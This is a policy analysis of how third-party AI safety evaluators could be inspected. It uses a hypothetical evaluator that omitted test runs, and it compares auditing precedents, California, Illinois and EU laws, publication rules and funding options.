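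Raji and colleagues studied auditing in other fields and concluded that companies should ideally not choose or pay their own auditors. They cited the PCAOB's experience in recommending an oversight board, either inside a public agency or as a separate public interest institution. The board would set standards and monitor auditors. It could also discipline them, make them rotate between clients, and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

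Some of the best evidence in their survey comes from a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, which were more accurate when auditors were paid from a common pool instead of by the firms they audited. They also cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, in which monitors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Inspectors of AI evaluators could have the same problem. With only a few evaluators to inspect, the same people could end up visiting Hollin every year and become more lenient as they got to know Tomas.

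Brundage and colleagues made an "auditor of auditors" the second of their eight recommendations. A government would approve the body's standards, and the body could fine auditors, revoke their accreditation or refer serious cases for enforcement. It would be a nonprofit outside the civil service so that it could pay enough to compete with the AI industry for staff. They suggest that it could inspect an audit by having a separate auditor repeat it with the same access as the first.

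But re-performance would do little to expose omitted findings. An auditor who repeated Hollin's 200 one-hour runs would learn nothing about the four-hour runs unless she thought to try a longer time limit.

Several of the proposal's listed authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that the new body might inspect. They may not endorse every claim in it, but their involvement is mild evidence that not all evaluators would resist inspection.

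Brundage and colleagues worry that a government or the industry might capture the new body. They suggest varied sources of funding, a board with many members from outside AI and auditing, and letting several governments appoint and remove board members. Sharing this power would make it harder for a single agency to replace most of the board, as the SEC did at the PCAOB. But each government would have to pass its own law before the body could demand files in its territory. The PCAOB already has this problem with governments that don't let it inspect their accounting firms.

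*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mostly in critical industries in the United States, to work out which AI tests governments should run themselves. Public bodies did more of the work where information was sensitive, checking was expensive, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors, which is close to what the PCAOB does.

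Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that need full or partial access to a model's internal workings. Private evaluators could run tests from the outside, under public oversight. Government AI institutes would also review other organisations' audits, using information from both the auditors and the developers. The study describes how existing regimes divide the work but doesn't measure which division works best. Under this scheme, a private evaluator like Hollin could still have tested Tern, and a government institute might have read the file afterwards.

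### AEF-1 as a standard to inspect against

An inspector needs a standard to work from, because a deficiency is a failure to meet one. AEF-1 is an obvious candidate because evaluators helped to develop it. According to Brundage and colleagues, it covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, the limits on access and the constraints on publication. They also say that the AI Evaluator Forum recommends baseline standards for drafting agreements between evaluators and developers.

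An inspector with Hollin's file could check Hollin's disclosures on each of these subjects. If the access agreement let Marlowe block the report, but Hollin had written that Marlowe could only comment on it, the inspector could identify a clear deficiency without knowing anything about network security.

Hollin could be honest on all four subjects, though, and still leave out the four-hour runs. Under AEF-1, SecureBio states whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions, which comes closer to catching such an omission. But Hollin itself cut the paragraph after Marlowe's comment, and Tomas might not have thought of this as a redaction. An inspection body could add a short rule that an evaluator must account for every run in an engagement and give a reason for leaving out any material result.

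### What the California laws allow

One can judge how close a law comes to inspection by asking whether anyone has the power to demand an evaluator's files, how often they can do so, and whether the public would learn of deficiencies.

California's SB 813, which became law on September 9, 2026, lets a state agency designate AI auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations". Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law does not require developers to hire such an organisation or evaluators to become one.

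According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 2028 to write its criteria and its procedures for withdrawing a designation. In these procedures, it must consider factors including poor documentation and material misrepresentations in audit reports. The agency could therefore withdraw Hollin's designation over the Tern report if it learned of the omission and considered it a misrepresentation. But SB 813 gives the agency no routine way to learn of it, because designated organisations' annual reports cover their methods, funding and governance and need not cover individual engagements.

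An earlier draft would have created a state commission to write standards for assessing AI models, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final text, the agency instead considers standards that others have written.

SB 813 has one rule worth copying. An organisation that redacts a document it files under the law must describe and justify the redaction in any published version, as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years. Under a similar rule for evaluation reports, readers of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* would have known where each removal was.

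The other law, AB 1405, is compulsory. From 2029, only auditors registered with the state agency may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls and processes needed for an AI system to comply with state law. Hollin tested what Tern could do, so Hollin's work might fall outside the law.

If AB 1405 did apply to Hollin, the agency could demand files only after receiving a report alleging a violation. It could then investigate and obtain whatever information it reasonably needed. Auditors may not prevent employees from making such reports or punish them for doing so. Ines could therefore make such a report, and the agency could ask to see the four-hour runs.

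Complaints are a useful signal. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections. Many residents and visitors might complain about a nursing home, but only a few people knew about the four-hour runs, so Tomas would guess at once who had reported him.

Even if Ines did complain, she might lose. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the audited company but does not address publication. Marlowe had read about the four-hour runs in the June 3 draft, so Hollin could argue that it had informed the only party it had to inform. The auditor must also keep for ten years the documentation "necessary to demonstrate the basis of the results". This leaves the same gap as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, since Hollin doesn't need the four-hour runs to demonstrate the basis of its 28% figure.

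AB 1405 requires the agency to publish auditors' registration details but not their deficiencies. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem, and an attentive reader might notice that the name was missing.

### Illinois, Washington and the European Union

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires independent audits of large frontier developers every year from 2028 under SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act addresses catastrophic risks, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines to include a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident.

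The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the report must describe each deviation and recommend improvements, and that the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. The public will therefore learn about the developer's deficiencies, which is more than California requires, but not whether the auditor left anything out of the report.

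The state and the public receive the redacted report, while the developer keeps the full one for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An official could start checking the redactions by comparing the two versions, which would be much quicker than reading 228 transcripts. To find a result missing from both, she would need the auditor's own file. The attorney general could presumably obtain that file in a lawsuit, but an inspector could examine it without first suspecting a problem.

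Skadden also reports that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a specific set of standards that require auditors to document their work. If Illinois meant the term in that sense, SB 315 might implicitly require proper working papers. If it meant only good practice in general, evaluators have little settled practice to follow.

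The document that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. It gives nobody a legal right to an evaluator's files, and any inspection or publication under it would depend on the companies' goodwill.

Press reports have also described a US plan for an AI body modelled on FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulator. Brundage and colleagues mention FINRA as a useful precedent. US brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which is funded by their fees and supervised by the SEC. FINRA examines its members regularly and can demand their records. It publishes disciplinary actions but not its examination reports.

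The powers of an AI version would depend on who its members were. If they were developers, the body could ask Marlowe for Hollin's report but would have no power over Hollin. If evaluators also joined, the body could read Hollin's file, but the organisations under inspection might then help to govern the inspector. Self-regulation had a poor record in auditing before 2002.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models (Article 91) and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). The Commission could ask Marlowe for the June 3 draft, but neither article lets it demand Hollin's own file.

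The AI Act's rules for notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk AI products, come nearer to inspection. Article 34 requires these bodies to give national authorities all relevant documents on request, including documents from the companies they assess, so that the authorities can monitor the bodies' work. Notified bodies don't do the kind of work that METR or Hollin does, but the article shows that a single sentence of law can give authorities the power to read an assessor's files.

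| Instrument | Can anyone demand the evaluator's files? | On what schedule? | Would the public learn of the evaluator's deficiencies? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 813 (California) | The agency can ask for documents to check an application | Annual report on methods, not on engagements | Not unless the agency chose to publish them |
| AB 1405 (California) | Yes, after a complaint | None | Only indirectly, if a name left the registry |
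| SB 315 (Illinois) | The state receives the redacted report | Annual audit of the developer | The published report covers the developer's deficiencies |
| White House document | Nobody has a legal right to them | None that anyone could enforce | Only if the companies and evaluators agreed |
| A body like FINRA | Yes, if evaluators were members | Regular | Disciplinary actions, but not examination reports |
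| EU AI Act | Yes, for notified bodies only | No fixed cycle | A public list shows which bodies have approval |

### Why letters would hide little

If a legislature created an inspection body, it would have to decide what the body could publish. The PCAOB names the audit firm and refers to the client by a letter. Dunmore Pratt has 140 clients, so "Issuer D" could be almost any of them. If Hollin published three reports in a year, on models from three developers, a reader would have a one in three chance of guessing which was "Developer B". If the inspection report added that the test concerned network security, the reader would know it was Marlowe.

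There is also less reason to withhold the model's name than an audited company's. If the PCAOB named Larkfield, investors might sell its shares because of a fault in Dunmore Pratt's work, even if Larkfield's accounts were right. An omitted finding in an evaluation is about the model itself, so people relying on the report need to know which model it concerns. Hollin has already told them that it tested Tern.

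Naming the developer makes it more important for the inspection body to hear from the developer before publishing. Larkfield has no right to see the PCAOB's draft or respond to it. Marlowe, however, should have a short period to point out errors and confidential details in the inspection body's draft, and the body should publish Marlowe's response.

The exception is an evaluation that ended without a report. If Marlowe withdrew Tern and never announced it, even a letter could reveal a secret product. The inspection body could wait until Marlowe released the model, or count the engagement in its annual totals without describing it.

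### Dangerous details and secrecy agreements

Some transcripts contain working attacks or instructions for handling a virus. The inspection body doesn't need to publish these, since it can say what an evaluator left out without reproducing the result. The UK AI Security Institute calls this "selective disclosure" when evaluators do it. For example, an inspector could write "The evaluator didn't report runs with a longer time limit, which make its conclusion about network attacks less certain" without telling an attacker much.

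A more serious danger is that thieves would target the inspection body. If it copied every evaluator's files, they could get all the successful jailbreaks by breaking into one place. To avoid this, inspectors could read the files at the evaluator's office and take away only their notes. Brundage and colleagues suggest other precautions for AI auditing, such as background checks, dividing sensitive material among several people, and using AI to paraphrase it.

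Hollin's contract with Marlowe probably bars it from showing Tern's transcripts to anyone else. Such agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. A statutory inspector could therefore read the file without putting Hollin in breach, whereas a voluntary inspector would need Marlowe's consent.

An earlier version of AB 1405 would have dealt with part of this problem by letting auditors disclose confidential information in response to an official inquiry, or to organisations that review auditors' quality control. The final text leaves out both provisions. Evaluators can still ask for a clause in the access agreement that allows a named inspection body to read the file under the same duty of secrecy. If the AI Evaluator Forum included such a clause in the standard terms it recommends, a small evaluator wouldn't have to negotiate for it alone.

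### What to publish, and when

If the inspectors find the four-hour runs and conclude that Hollin should have reported them, they could publish only the type of deficiency, publish the deficiency only if Hollin fails to fix it, or tell only a regulator.

| Method | What happens in Hollin's case | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish the type of deficiency | "One of 12 reports omitted a material variation in test conditions" | Other evaluators learn what to avoid | Readers of the Tern report don't know that it was the one |
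| Publish only what goes unremedied | Hollin amends its report, and the inspectors publish nothing | Readers get the missing result | Hollin loses very little by waiting until an inspector catches it |
| Tell a regulator alone | An official reads about the runs | Dangerous details stay secret | The public learns nothing, and the official may do nothing |

Publishing only the type of deficiency, without naming the report, would be vague and unfair. Readers who learned that one report in 12 had an omission would have reason to doubt all 12, including the 11 complete ones.

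The second method resembles the PCAOB's rule on quality control criticisms, but the PCAOB gives firms 12 months, and Tern might be obsolete by then. Thirty days would be enough to add a sentence about 20 runs. The remedy is also more useful than in auditing, because the amended report gives readers the missing information.

Letting Hollin fix the report privately would remove much of the deterrent. If caught, it would only have to add a sentence, so even certain detection wouldn't deter it when the benefit of leaving the result out outweighed that trouble. The amended report should therefore state that the correction followed an inspection. This would embarrass Hollin somewhat, but less than if the inspectors had announced the omission themselves.

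Reporting an omitted finding only to a regulator makes sense when revealing that the finding exists would be dangerous, but it would be a mistake as a general rule. The FDA had the full results of the antidepressant trials for years while doctors read the favourable versions, and a regulator given an evaluator's omitted findings might be just as passive. The inspection body could at least publish how many omissions it had reported in confidence, so that a legislature could ask what the regulator did about them.

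Inspectors should probably give the evaluator a month to correct its report, with a note about the inspection, and name the evaluator and the engagement if it doesn't. If Marlowe uses a contractual right to block Hollin's correction, the inspectors should publish their own statement that the report omits a material result, and say who prevented the correction.

### Whether developers would still give access

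The most serious objection to a voluntary scheme is that a developer might refuse to work with an evaluator that had to open its files. Marlowe could choose an evaluator that hadn't joined, or keep Hollin but tell it less. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* observes that the access an evaluator gets "ends up shaping the entire methodology". Inspection might then produce complete reports on weaker tests.

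A developer has some reason to accept inspection. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, says that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims and add independence. People should have more confidence in a report that an inspector might check than in one that nobody can check. But the Forum recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", and a developer that decides for itself what is appropriate can avoid an unwelcome evaluator without explaining why.

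A law could do more by covering every evaluator, so that Marlowe would gain nothing by switching, but Marlowe could still refuse all of them. SB 315 partly addresses this from 2028, when large developers will need an outside auditor every year. However, the auditor could meet its duties by examining policies and controls, without testing what the model can do. If a legislature wants inspected evaluations, it will probably have to require the evaluations too. Until it does, an inspection body should compare the access evaluators get before and after it begins work. If access falls sharply, the body may be doing more harm than good.

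### Who would pay

Inspection could take little staff time. If two inspectors spent two weeks on each of 12 engagements a year, they would need 48 person-weeks, or about one full-time job. Using language models to scan the transcripts would cost extra. An inspection body would also need managers, lawyers, secure offices and experts in subjects like virology. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees, but those employees would do much more than read files.

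Administering an inspection system might cost more than reading the working papers. The California agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That version included a register and a way to report misconduct, but no regular inspections.

The law lets the agency charge registration fees up to its reasonable costs. If 20 auditors split a $5 million annual budget equally, each would pay $250,000 a year. The actual fee should be much lower, because many kinds of AI auditor will have to register. A body that inspected only frontier evaluators, however, would have few organisations to share its costs. METR accepts no payment for evaluations, so any fee it paid would come out of its donations.

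Inspection would also take up evaluators' time. If five people worked on Tern for three weeks, and two of them then spent a week answering the inspectors' questions, that would add about 13% to the staff time. A large accounting firm can hire a department to deal with inspectors, but Hollin would have to take Ines and Tomas away from the next evaluation.

The simplest way to fund an inspector is to charge the developers. Public companies, rather than audit firms, provide much of the PCAOB's funding, and a similar levy on AI developers would be small compared with the cost of training a model. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund for assessments, because philanthropic support is unpredictable and insufficient. Stein and colleagues favour a mix of public money and industry fees.

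Raji and colleagues' evidence from a trial of environmental audits supports pooling, since auditors did better when their money didn't come directly from the firms they audited. But the government distributed the money in that trial. If developers could stop paying into the fund, they would have influence over both the evaluators and their inspector, so the levy should be compulsory.

### Whether the rules would harden too early

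Evaluation methods change every few months, and a detailed rulebook could force evaluators to keep using old ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that people who have to meet a measure start working towards the measure instead of its purpose, and that standards that take years to revise fall behind models that change within months. They recommend lasting goals with flexible practices. Audit firms' complaints about documentation rules suggest that this is hard, because an inspector can check whether a form is complete much more easily than whether a judgement was sound.

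An inspector looking for omissions needs few rules about how to test a model. Hollin could use any task, time limit or scoring method it liked, as long as it kept all the runs and explained what it left out. Those duties would still apply if evaluation methods changed completely. The rule on materiality is more likely to cause trouble, because inspectors would have to apply it to kinds of tests that don't exist yet.

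A trial period could reduce the risk. For the first year or two, inspectors could read the files of a few volunteers, discuss possible omissions with them in private, and publish only anonymised examples. Evaluators would learn what inspectors considered material, and inspectors would learn which of their rules were pointless. Volunteers would probably be the most careful evaluators, so inspectors shouldn't treat a low rate of omissions among them as typical.

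### Inspecting the government's own evaluators

Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute have the technical staff to read a private evaluator's file, and Stein and colleagues want them to review other organisations' audits. But these institutes are evaluators too, and they depend on developers for access. Their governments may also want to attract AI companies or avoid alarming the public. If the institutes ran the most sensitive tests, as Stein and colleagues recommend, they would also hold the files that are hardest for outsiders to see.

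Private evaluators could reasonably complain of unfairness if an institute inspected them while nobody inspected the institute. The institutes could inspect one another through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Japan, Kenya and Singapore. The institutes would understand the work, but this would be peer review, and when US audit firms reviewed one another, they gave clean reviews almost every time. Governments might also refuse to show one another tests that bear on national security.

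A national audit office would be more independent. Britain's National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office already have legal powers to obtain records from government bodies, and they report to the legislature instead of the executive. Their staff would need help from people who can read transcripts and don't work for the institute under inspection, but the field is so small that many of these experts would have worked there before.
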